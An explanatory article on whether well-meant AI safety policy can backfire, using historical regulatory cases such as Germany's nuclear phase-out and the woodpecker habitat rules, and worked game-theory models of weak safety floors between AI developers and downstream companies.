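# Can well-intentioned AI safety policy backfire, and where do experts disagree about it?

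## What does it mean for an AI safety policy to backfire?

AI safety policy covers the laws, government programmes and company rules that aim to keep artificial intelligence from doing very large-scale harm. A policy backfires if it leaves the world in more danger than if nobody had adopted it. People who agree that the dangers are real still disagree about particular measures, and some think certain measures would backfire. There is little record to judge by, because the disasters these policies aim to prevent have mostly never happened and nearly all of the policies are recent. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission describes in *AI Act* as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere, dates from 2024. Deciding whether a policy has backfired also means comparing the world with one in which the policy was never adopted. Nobody can observe that other world, and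 much of the disagreement over AI policy is about what it would be like.

### Three risks

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing aims its developers or users did not intend. It can happen because developers train a model on examples and rewards instead of writing its aims directly, and what it learns to pursue can differ from what they had in mind. This is a nuisance in a weak system, but people could lose the ability to correct or switch off a system that can plan, run code and act for days without supervision. The worry has spread well beyond researchers. China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) made preventing loss of control one of five governing principles in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The committee wrote that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control.

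An engineered pandemic would begin with a pathogen that somebody had built or altered. The danger predates modern AI, but AI adds to it because a model that can explain laboratory methods or help design biological sequences may let people do this work who now lack the skill. The same help is useful to vaccine developers, which makes rules in this area hard to write. Concordia AI, which follows Chinese policy in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had flagged the combination of AI and biology as a risk, alongside loss of control.

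Power concentration is the risk that a small group, company or government gains control that others can no longer check. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, and AI that can do those jobs weakens this check on their power. A company could gain such control by pulling far ahead of its rivals, and a government could gain it by taking control of AI companies. Many safety rules work by giving somebody authority over the technology, so they could increase this risk.

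### The instruments

The mildest kind of policy is disclosure, which requires a company to publish how it manages certain dangers or to report accidents to an official body. Testing rules require somebody to examine a model for dangerous abilities, and an audit checks whether the company did what it said it did. Licensing is much stricter, since nobody may train or release a model without official permission. Aviation is a common comparison for this kind of strict oversight. *Global tug of war over AI rules* (Chee, Koh and Lee, 2026) describes what industry figures in Singapore think an aviation-style system could look like, with an international body setting rules and national regulators enforcing them. Liability makes a company pay after its product has done harm, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to take care.

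Other policies restrict who gets the technology, or when. Export controls limit which countries can buy the advanced chips used to train and run models, and they can also cover AI itself. According to Concordia AI, China had new AI export controls of its own by late October 2026. Limits on release keep a model's trained parameters off the public internet, or reserve the model for vetted users. A pause temporarily halts some kind of development, while milder proposals, such as the 2026 call to pace development, would only slow it. Companies also write their own rules, called safety frameworks, in which they publicly state which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them.

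Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, sort measures like these by their design and by where they apply in the supply chain, from chip manufacturers to end users. Their design questions include whether a measure prevents harm or responds to it, whether it strengthens defenders or weakens attackers, and how it affects the concentration of power. They also observe that measures get blunter the further upstream they apply. A limit on chips affects everything the chips could be used for, including medical research, whereas a rule for hospital software affects only that software. A blunter policy has more chances to affect things it wasn't aimed at, though bluntness alone doesn't make it backfire.

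Only some of these instruments were law in December 2026. The United States had no general federal AI statute. In mid-September Congress was far from agreement and President Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In November Senate Democrats were debating how to set rules quickly in the next Congress, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). State legislators, by contrast, introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The EU's AI Act applies in stages, which the European Parliament's research service sets out in *AI Act* (2025). Bans on certain practices took effect on 2 February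 2025, rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and most of the rest on 2 August 2026. An amendment in 2026 moved the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. China had no single national AI law on 4 November 2026, when Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) that work on one would speed up. China relies on narrower rules, including measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, and an AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. DLA Piper covers both in *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The authorities can take down a public AI service that has not completed the required filing, as Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains.

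### Backfire and its baseline

A policy backfires when it leaves the harm it targets, or total serious harm, greater than it would have been without the policy. What would have happened without the policy is the baseline. Write $T$ for the expected amount of the targeted harm and $S$ for the expected total of serious harm. The policy backfires if

$$T_{\text{policy}} > T_{\text{baseline}} \quad \text{or} \quad S_{\text{policy}} > S_{\text{baseline}}.$$

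"Expected" matters here because the harms in question are rare and enormous. A biosecurity law changes the odds of a catastrophe, so ten years without one would not prove that the law worked, since that was likely anyway. "This policy could backfire" is also a much weaker claim than "this policy backfires in expectation". Suppose a rule has a 30% chance of adding five units of harm and a 70% chance of removing five. On average it removes two units, so it might well be worth having, even though its critics can describe quite accurately how it would go wrong.

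To tell whether a law has backfired, we have to compare the danger with what it would have been in the same year without the law. AI systems grow more capable every year, so the danger may be higher two years after a law passes than on the day it passed, even if the law is doing a lot of good. The comparison therefore depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Companies might have tested their models anyway. A different legislature might have acted, or the same one might have passed something stricter after an accident.

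Whether a policy backfires can depend on what it is compared with. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that US senators were negotiating in September 2026. The bill would have put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. Compared with having no rules at all, such a bill would almost certainly add protection. Compared with letting states keep their laws and pass more, it would add protection only if the federal rules did more than the state rules they displaced. Two sides could therefore agree on every clause and still disagree about whether the bill makes people safer, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

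Curl and Rozenshtein make a similar point about biased algorithms. Restricting software that judges job applicants or defendants could mean going back to human decision-makers, who have biases of their own. Whether the restriction helps therefore depends on how the software compares with those people, and comparing it with a perfectly fair judge instead will give the wrong answer.

### What backfire is not

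Critics often make several complaints about a policy at once, and most of these don't amount to saying that it backfires. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU's AI Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment was "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. The first complaint is that the law is too burdensome, and the second is that the amendment is useless. Both may be right, but neither implies that Europeans face more danger from AI than they would have without the law. A useless policy backfires only if something else happens, for instance if people rely on it and drop their own precautions.

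Another complaint is that a policy achieves its aim but sacrifices too much. Curl and Rozenshtein note that heavy restrictions on what chatbots may discuss could lead them to refuse sensitive subjects, making them worse teachers and research assistants. That loss is a legitimate reason to oppose a rule, but it counts towards backfire only when it is itself a serious harm. If the refusals delayed work on a vaccine during an outbreak, for example, the extra deaths would count.

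A policy that lowers one risk and raises another is the hardest case to classify. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a measure that spreads AI across more hands, which makes enforcement harder. Such a measure would reduce the risk of power concentration but might well increase the risk of misuse. Whether it backfires depends on how large each change is and how bad one thinks each outcome is, so pointing out the added risk of misuse does little to settle the question.

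### A worked example

Suppose a country requires companies to get a licence before releasing a frontier model, with the aim of preventing an engineered pandemic. All the numbers here are invented. With the licence in force, every company tests only to the official standard. Over the next ten years, the chance of an engineered pandemic is 12 in 1,000, and the chance that some group uses AI to seize unchecked power is 15 in 1,000. The chance of such a seizure would have been 10 in 1,000 without the licence, but licensing raises it by leaving fewer companies and giving officials leverage over those that remain.

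The pandemic risk without the licence depends on what the companies would have done on their own. The table shows three possibilities, with each risk in chances per 1,000.

| Testing by companies without a licence | Pandemic risk, without → with licence | Power risk, without → with licence | Sum, without → with licence | Judged on the pandemic alone | Judged on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
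| None | 20 → 12 | 10 → 15 | 30 → 27 | Success | Success |
| Patchy | 14 → 12 | 10 → 15 | 24 → 27 | Success | Backfire |
| Thorough | 10 → 12 | 10 → 15 | 20 → 27 | Backfire | Backfire |

The licence and its effects once in force are the same in all three rows. Somebody who believes that companies would otherwise test nothing will call the licence a success whether or not they count power concentration. Somebody who thinks companies would have tested thoroughly will conclude that it led them to test less. In the middle row, people who agree on what companies would have done without the licence still disagree about whether it backfired, because only some of them count power concentration.

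Adding the two columns also assumes that a seizure of power is as bad as a pandemic. If it is $w$ times as bad, the weighted total in the middle row is $12 + 15w$ with the licence and $14 + 10w$ without it. The licence gives the lower total when $w$ is below 0.4. A person who thinks a seizure of power is a third as bad as a pandemic should therefore support the licence, and one who thinks it is half as bad should oppose it. More research on testing would not settle their disagreement, because it is about values. In the bottom row, the licence raises both risks, so it is worse whatever $w$ is.

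Whether a policy counts as backfiring can also depend on the time period and the places considered. A measure may lower the danger this year and raise it five years from now. If a rule drives risky work abroad, the country's own laboratories look safer, but a pandemic that starts elsewhere can still reach that country.

### How a policy comes to backfire

The numbers in the example were changed to illustrate the arithmetic. In practice, such changes happen because a company, a rival government, an official or a voter reacts to the policy. Eight ways this can happen come up repeatedly in the debate over AI.

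- Shifted responsibility: a rule makes one party answerable for safety, and others who could have prevented the harm do less.
- False confidence: a passed test or a published report persuades people that a system is safer than it is, and they take risks they would have avoided.
- Displacement: the activity moves to people or places the rule does not reach.
- Overhang: unused chips and algorithms build up while a rule holds development back, and a sudden jump follows when the rule ends.
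- Regulatory capture: regulation comes to serve the companies under it instead of the public.
- Misuse of powers: officials or companies turn authority that exists for safety to other ends.
- Information hazards: true information that a policy causes people to produce or publish helps someone do harm.
- Political backlash: a costly or unpopular rule turns voters or legislators against the whole subject, and better rules fail later.

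## How often has well-meant regulation backfired in other fields?

AI rules are too new for us to know which of these mechanisms matter most, but there is some evidence from older fields. Economists have studied rules on nuclear power, wildlife, privacy and road safety by estimating what would have happened without them. Several of these rules caused unintended harm. It is much harder to show that they did more harm than good, and harder still to estimate from them how often regulation backfires.

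### Swapping one danger for another

Germany had seventeen nuclear reactors when the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in March 2011. Within months, the government had permanently shut eight of them and decided to close the rest by 2022 to end the risk of a nuclear accident. But other power stations had to replace the electricity the reactors had supplied.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what replaced the nuclear output lost up to 2017, by which time ten reactors had closed. To separate the effect of the closures from the rapid growth of renewables and changes in fuel prices, they trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, weather, prices and power plants. They used it to predict what each plant would have generated with and without the closures. The closures cut nuclear output by about 53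 terawatt-hours a year. Hard-coal plants generated 28.5 terawatt-hours more than they otherwise would have, an increase of about a third, and gas plants and imports supplied much of the rest. They estimated that the extra air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year.

These figures are less certain than they look. When Jarvis and colleagues used pollution-monitor readings instead of the plants' reported emissions, their estimate of the annual cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion, though that method counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. In the later journal version, the total cost is €3 to €8 billion a year.

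The baseline is also open to dispute. Grist's report on the working paper explained that new renewables produced more than enough electricity to replace the closed reactors' output. Attributing the coal deaths to the phase-out therefore assumes that Germany would have built those renewables anyway, and that they would have displaced coal if the reactors had kept running. The government raised its 2020 renewables target from 30% to 35% after the decision, so the researchers reran the model with 30 terawatt-hours less renewable power in the scenario without closures. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) states that the result survives such adjustments and persists through 2019.

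Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, compared Germany with a weighted mix of other countries. They found that Germany's extra carbon emissions from fossil fuels shrank over time and disappeared by 2023, because its renewables grew faster. They didn't count deaths, but their results suggest that the yearly damage was falling too.

Estimates of the total death toll vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* (Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 5,800. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, puts it at 19,200 for 2011 to 2023, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the lost nuclear power.

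The closures may also have prevented accidents. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that Fukushima will cost $330 to $750 billion. For avoided accidents alone to be worth $12 billion a year, the reactors would have had to cause a disaster on that scale every 28 to 63 years had they stayed open. Using the lowest published cost of the phase-out and the highest cost of an accident, one about every two centuries would be enough. Few people who think German reactors were reasonably well run would expect accidents even that often. So the phase-out probably backfired in the sense that it raised total serious harm, even though it lowered the risk it was aimed at.

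### Acting before the rule applies

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibits landowners from damaging an endangered animal's habitat, but only once the animal lives on their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker, for example, nests in old pines, and under the rules of the 1980s a single colony could cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber they could no longer cut. Landowners could legally avoid this loss by cutting the trees before any woodpeckers arrived.

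*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested whether landowners cut timber early to avoid the Act's restrictions. The study used 1,199 privately owned forest plots in North Carolina, surveyed by the government in 1984 and 1990, and counted the woodpecker colonies near each one. Owners with many colonies nearby were more likely to cut, and cut younger trees. For a 50-year-old stand, the chance of harvest was about 44% with no woodpeckers within 15 miles and about 51% in areas with many. Lueck and Michael estimated that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 acres to avoid the Act, enough to house 25 to 76 colonies. In the Sandhills, the region with the most birds, they estimated a loss of habitat for 21 to 67 colonies. Only 84 colonies lived on private land there in the early 1980s.

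This is good evidence that the Act destroyed some habitat, but it doesn't establish that the Act backfired. The law also stopped owners who already had woodpeckers from cutting, and Lueck and Michael had no way to estimate how much forest that saved, so they say they cannot calculate the net effect. An article in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, went further, citing their study as one of four that together gave "powerful evidence" that the Act may be endangering species on private land.

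Officials later relaxed the rules. In 1992 they roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect for each colony, and in 1995 they began a programme called Safe Harbor, under which an owner who looks after the existing birds faces no new restrictions if more arrive. Lueck and Michael (2004), in *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, surveyed 530 landowners about the years 1993 to 1997 and found little sign of early cutting, although they had less data for those years. The Interior Department credits Safe Harbor agreements, which now cover about 2.5 million acres, with an increase in woodpeckers on private land. In October 2024 the government moved the bird from "endangered" to the less serious "threatened" category. According to ABC News' *Red-cockaded woodpeckers' recovery in southeast leads to status change*, the population had risen from a low of 1,470 clusters in the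 1970s to about 7,800. In 1990 it was reasonable to suspect that the Act was hurting the woodpecker, but by 2024 that was much harder to argue.

Even a proposed rule can have this effect. Lueck and Michael mention that when North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter limits on draining wetlands in 1999, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual yearly amount within a few months.

### High costs that are not backfire

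The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people rights over their personal data, took effect on 25 May 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of available apps and that launches of new ones fell by half. They also estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps in the long run, using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them.

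Google's removal of outdated apps may explain some of the drop in Play Store apps that Janßen and colleagues attributed to the GDPR. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that the number of apps began falling in late March 2018, two months before the law took effect, when more than 116,000 disappeared in one day. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps. Apple's store, which the GDPR also covered, offers a rough comparison. It lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and had lost nearly as large a share beforehand. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes and judged that they came too early or too late to explain the drop, but the Oxford researchers think Janßen and colleagues missed this purge. The Oxford researchers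 accept that the GDPR may have made some apps unviable, but argue that nobody can separate its effect from that of the purge without data that Google holds.

Even if the original numbers are right, they don't show that the GDPR backfired. The law was meant to protect privacy, and the NBER, which circulated the study, notes in its summary, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, that European apps became less intrusive. Losing a third of apps matters, but most of those apps were not preventing serious harm. Many arguments that AI regulation "backfires" by slowing innovation likewise point to lost innovation without showing that it makes people less safe.

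### Weaknesses that outlast the rule

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, mainly so that its intelligence agencies could still read foreign communications. Software makers responded by building a deliberately weak "export-grade" mode into products used around the world. The government relaxed the restrictions around 2000, but much of the software kept the weak mode.

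In 2015 *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described Logjam, an attack on export-grade encryption. An attacker between a browser and a website could trick both into using short export-grade keys, even though both supported much stronger ones. After a week of preparatory computing, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The attack worked against about 7% of the million most popular websites with encrypted connections, and the major browsers then stopped accepting such short keys.

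So a rule meant to protect American security left American websites, among others, open to attack fifteen years after it had lapsed. The researchers measured how many sites were vulnerable, but nobody knows how many attackers took advantage, and there is no public record of what the intelligence agencies gained in the 1990s. We therefore don't know whether the policy did more harm than good overall, but by then the harm it did to bystanders served no purpose.

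### Risk compensation

People who feel safer may take more risks, an effect known as risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known version of this argument in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). He used data on American road deaths from before the federal safety standards of the 1960s to predict what later death rates would have been without the standards. Actual death rates were no lower than predicted. Peltzman argued that the standards did protect people inside cars, but that drivers responded by driving more dangerously, so more pedestrians died.

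For a measure to backfire this way, the change in behaviour has to be large. Suppose a device cuts the harm in each accident by a fraction $p$, and careless driving raises the number of accidents by a fraction $c$. Total harm rises only if

$$(1-p)(1+c) > 1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad c > \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A device that halves the harm drivers suffer in each accident would increase their total harm only if it made them crash more than twice as often. The device doesn't protect pedestrians, so any extra carelessness by drivers only adds to pedestrians' risk.

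Later researchers had better data because US states introduced seat-belt laws at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compared belt use and deaths across the states. It found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's road-safety agency had assumed, and found no significant evidence that belted drivers drove more carelessly. Belted drivers may still have become slightly more careless, but the results are strong evidence that this didn't cancel the benefit of belts.

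Peltzman's argument about pedestrians may matter more for AI than his argument about drivers. A driver who takes more risks is also in danger, but an AI company that takes more risks because it has passed a safety test mostly endangers other people, so it has less reason to hold back.

### Rules that worked

Seat-belt laws worked better than a prominent critic's theory would have predicted. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, also did better than critics expected. Manufacturers had warned for years that these chemicals would be hard and expensive to replace, but industry found substitutes and every country eventually joined. In its 2022 assessment, the treaty's scientific panel expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The treaty also addressed displacement by restricting trade in the chemicals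 with countries that hadn't joined, so producers had little to gain by moving to one.

People who favour AI regulation often cite aviation. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, put the risk of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 per flight for American and Canadian passengers in 1959, and at about 1 in 29 million in the US or EU in recent years. They credit increasingly strict regulation for the drop. Regulation almost certainly helped, but aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved over the same decades, and some of that would have happened without regulators. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes, and it has the same flaw as the GDPR study, which also lacked a control group.

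### Why these cases give no base rate

We can't use cases like these to estimate what share of well-meant rules backfire, because people write about the rules that backfired and give little attention to dull rules that work. That share would be a sensible starting point for judging a new rule.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let $b$ be the share of all rules that backfire, $f$ the chance that somebody writes up a rule that backfired, and $s$ the chance that somebody writes up one that didn't. The share of backfires in a collection of case studies is then

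$$\frac{bf}{bf + (1-b)s}.$$

If 5% of rules backfire, and half of those become case studies while only 2% of the others do, then 57% of the case studies will be about backfires. A reader who took those case studies as typical would overestimate how often rules backfire by more than tenfold. Case studies can also understate the problem, because researchers might never notice a rule that made things slightly worse, and officials seldom pay for studies that could embarrass them.

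Researchers also choose cases where an effect would be easy to detect. Lueck and Michael picked the woodpecker partly because it needs a type of forest that owners can easily remove, and because no other endangered species in their study area complicated the analysis. They warn that owners are less likely to destroy habitat pre-emptively where it is harder to remove or more spread out. Their estimate therefore can't be applied to the whole Act, let alone to regulation in general.

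Definitions also make it harder to count how often regulation backfires. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) defines regulatory failure as intervention that either misses its stated objectives or produces net social harm. This is reasonable, but a count based on it would combine useless rules with harmful ones. Even with a strict definition, someone would have to classify each case, and experts still disagree about the baseline for German electricity after more than a decade of hourly data. A reliable estimate would need a list of rules drawn up before anyone knew their results, and a baseline for each that both supporters and critics accepted.

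### What carries over to AI

The cases are more useful as a guide to what to look for in a particular rule. In Germany, demand for electricity continued after the government closed nuclear plants. Demand for AI would also continue if a government restricted some developers, and software moves across borders more easily than power stations do. Carvão and colleagues warn that overregulated firms may move to looser jurisdictions or design around the rules in ways that keep the risk and make it harder to see. But the German policy did harm because coal was more dangerous than the nuclear power it replaced. Whether restricting AI developers would do similar harm depends on how careful their replacements are, which has to be checked case by case.

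The woodpecker case applies rather well to AI. Like the forest owners, AI companies know what they own better than officials do and can act first. A company that expects a strict rule next year has a reason to release its model this year. If the strictest duties apply only once somebody finds a dangerous ability, it also has a reason not to look very hard for one. Safe Harbor suggests a remedy, making sure that the people who find the problem don't lose by it. How long the damage lasts depends on the kind of release. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't take back an open-weight model once others have downloaded it.

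The rule on export-grade encryption is an even closer match because it was also a security rule about software. Programmers built the rule's assumptions into code that other people then relied on, and repealing the rule didn't remove them. Carvão and colleagues make the related point that detailed requirements for emerging technologies can freeze early assumptions into law. Something similar could happen with AI if a law set a particular technical test or threshold and companies built their systems around it.

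Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power also came within weeks of a frightening accident. According to Jarvis and colleagues, 81% of residents still supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey, although it probably killed more people than it saved. Deaths from air pollution are hard to trace to any one power station, whereas people remember a reactor accident. Legislators writing AI rules after a disaster would face the same pressure to prevent a repeat, and might overlook dangers that had not yet made the news.

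None of these cases tests George Stigler's theory that regulation tends to end up serving the firms it regulates. Coal smoke kills people and loggers cut trees every year, so researchers could count the damage, and in the woodpecker's case officials relaxed the rules within about a decade. AI's worst risks don't provide a yearly count like this, so officials correcting an AI rule would have to rely on less severe accidents and on what companies report about their own systems.

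## Can a weak AI safety rule be worse than no rule?

Weak AI safety rules are often the easiest to pass. Researchers can't judge their effects by counting AI catastrophes, so some start from incentives and work out how profit-seeking companies would respond. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, would prefer a strong international ban on superintelligent AI, but asks how much light-touch rules could reduce the risk of extinction in the meantime. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, proved that in a simple model of the AI industry, a rule that demands less than companies already do can make products less safe.

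The problem arises because two companies often contribute to the same AI product. One develops a general-purpose model, and the other adapts it to a particular product or market. With software that summarises doctors' notes, for example, the developer trains and tests the underlying model, and a medical software company checks how well it handles clinical notes. If the law makes only the medical company answerable for the finished product, the developer can do less and leave the medical company to make up the difference. Economists call this free-riding. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares such a law to one that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duty on their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks.

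The rule backfires only if the developer cuts its safety effort by more than the medical company adds. If the two amounts are equal, free-riding leaves the product as safe as before.

### The game

Laufer and colleagues set this up as a game with four steps.

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the developer's model, for the finished product, or for both.
2. The developer decides how much to invest in safety and performance, or drops out.
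3. The downstream company sees what the developer has done and adds to it, or drops out.
4. The product goes on sale, and the companies split the revenue in a proportion they already know.

Each company tries to maximize its profit, which is its share of the revenue minus what it spent. Customers pay more for a product that is safer or performs better. If either company drops out, there is no product and both earn nothing. The developer moves first and plans around what it predicts the downstream company will do.

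Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's 2025 preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, also contains a version with safety alone, which is easier to follow. Let $x$ be the safety the developer adds and $y$ the safety the downstream company adds, so that the product's final safety is $x+y$. Suppose that revenue equals final safety, that the companies split it equally, and that each pays the square of the safety it adds. The profits are then

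$$\text{developer: } \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y) - x^2 \qquad \text{downstream company: } \tfrac{1}{2}(x+y) - y^2.$$

Squaring the cost makes each improvement more expensive than the one before.

### A worked example

Without any rules, a small increase in safety earns the developer 0.5 per unit in revenue and costs it $2x$ per unit, where $x$ is the safety it has already added. The developer stops when the two are equal, at $x = 0.25$. The downstream company faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.50. Each company earns 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.0625 on safety, for a profit of 0.1875.

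In this unregulated case, the downstream company adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done. If the developer did less on safety, nobody would make up the difference, so the product would sell for less and the developer would lose money.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.45 on the finished product, below the 0.50 the companies were already reaching, and makes only the downstream company responsible for meeting it. If the developer then adds nothing, the downstream company has to reach 0.45 by itself instead of stopping at 0.25. This costs it $0.45^2 = 0.2025$ and leaves a profit of $0.225 - 0.2025 = 0.0225$, which is still better than dropping out. The developer gets half the revenue, 0.225, without spending anything. That is more than the 0.1875 it made before, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

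A floor of 0.30 has no effect. The developer would get 0.15, half the floor, by adding nothing and 0.1875 by investing, so it keeps investing and the product's safety stays at 0.50. The two payoffs are equal at a floor of 0.375. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 backfire because the developer does better by adding nothing. Floors just above 0.375 do the most harm, reducing the product's safety by about a quarter.

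The table gives the results for these floors and several others, using the same formulas.

| Floor | Developer adds | Downstream company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Downstream company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.30 on the product | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.45 on the product | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
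| 0.60 on the product | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.30 on the developer | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.30 on the developer, 0.60 on the product | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A floor of 0.60 on the product alone raises safety, but the developer does just enough to keep its partner from dropping out and takes all the profit. If the developer must also meet a floor of 0.30, the product is equally safe and each company makes 0.21, since $0.30 - 0.30^2 = 0.21$. Both are better off than without any rules.

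### When weak rules backfire

Laufer and colleagues proved that this result holds in every version of their game with squared costs in which both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation. In each version, some minimum safety requirement for the downstream company, set just below the level the product would have reached anyway, makes the product less safe. If safety work interfered with performance so much that neither company would do any voluntarily, there would be none for a rule to reduce.

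The proof shows that harmful floors exist but gives little indication of how common they are. In the published simulations, harmful floors covered a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly, while floors that benefited both companies covered a wider range. The harmful range also depends on how the companies share revenue. In the safety-only example, it runs from 0.45 to 0.50 if the developer gets a fifth of the revenue, and from about 0.30 to 0.50 if it gets four-fifths. A developer with a large share does most of the safety work when there are no rules, so it saves more by stopping.

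In this game, a safety floor can backfire only if it is below 0.50, the safety level the product would reach without rules. The product must meet the floor before anyone can sell it, so a floor at or above that level can't make it less safe. A very high floor could still make the companies abandon the product.

A floor that is strong when a regulator sets it can become weak later. If companies would otherwise reach only 0.30, a floor of 0.45 on the product helps. But if customers then start to care more about safety, so that companies would reach 0.50 on their own, the same floor keeps the product at 0.45. It becomes harmless again only once companies would voluntarily reach 0.60 or more. To avoid this, a regulator would have to keep raising the floor, and would need a good estimate of what companies would do without it.

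Regulating only the developer avoids the problem because no other company is then required to make up for safety investment the developer doesn't make. In the table, a floor of 0.30 on the developer raises safety to 0.55. It also slightly lowers the developer's profit and raises its partner's, so a developer that cares only about profit would prefer a rule on its customers. Regulating both companies works only if the developer's floor is high enough to keep it from cutting its investment too far. With floors of 0.05 on the developer and 0.45 on the product, the developer would cut its investment to 0.05 and the product's safety would still fall to 0.45.

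Companies can gain from rules that only limit their choices, because without those rules they may be unable to rely on each other's promises. Suppose the developer and the downstream company each promise to add 0.30 of safety, but no law enforces the promise. Once the developer has added its share, the downstream company makes 0.21 by keeping its promise and 0.2125 by adding only 0.25. It therefore breaks the promise, and the developer ends up with 0.185, less than if it had never agreed. The developer expects this, so it won't add the extra safety. Floors on both companies remove the temptation to break the promise, so economists would call them a commitment device.

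The preprint suggests that this could help explain why some companies call for regulation. But in the example, profits are highest with floors of 0.50 on the developer and 1.00 on the product. Higher floors would make the product safer but reduce both companies' profits, so a company's support for a rule doesn't show that the rule is strict enough.

### A model that reaches the opposite conclusion

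Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also studied a developer that supplies downstream companies, and found no backfiring. In the model, several of these companies compete with each other, like travel agencies that all use the same chatbot. The chatbot cuts their costs but sometimes causes harm, such as by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency pays for the damage. Both the developer and the agencies can make this harm rarer by investing in more safety training.

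In this model, a weak minimum safety requirement for the agencies has no effect. A stricter one never reduces the developer's investment and sometimes increases it, although a very strict one may lead agencies to give up the chatbot. Tsoy says the models disagree because the other one uses squared costs and doesn't model competition and bargaining directly.

One difference between the models is how downstream companies behave without a rule. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the downstream company adds a fixed amount of safety. In Tsoy's, each agency chooses a total level of safety and already makes up any shortfall from the developer. A minimum requirement below that level therefore gives the developer no new opportunity to leave safety work to the agency.

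The other difference is how the developer gets paid. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies split revenue in a fixed proportion, whatever the developer then does. They also let the companies renegotiate the split after learning of the rule, using three standard theories of bargaining, and still found that the rule could backfire. But the companies renegotiated before anyone invested, so the developer could cut its safety work afterwards without losing any of its share. In Tsoy's model, the companies settle the fee after the developer has invested. If the developer leaves a gap that the agencies must pay to fill, the chatbot is worth less to them and they pay a smaller fee.

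In the worked example, changing only the payment stops the backfiring. Costs are still squared, but the companies now agree a flat fee once the developer has invested, splitting equally the revenue that will remain after the downstream company's safety costs. The fee doesn't depend on how much safety the downstream company then adds, so that company keeps all of any extra revenue and adds 0.50. The developer adds 0.25, and the product reaches 0.75. With a floor of 0.70, if the developer added nothing, its partner would have to spend 0.49, leaving 0.21 to share, and the developer would get 0.105. The developer makes $0.25 - 0.0625 = 0.1875$ if it continues to add 0.25, so it has no reason to stop. The same is true for every floor below 0.75.

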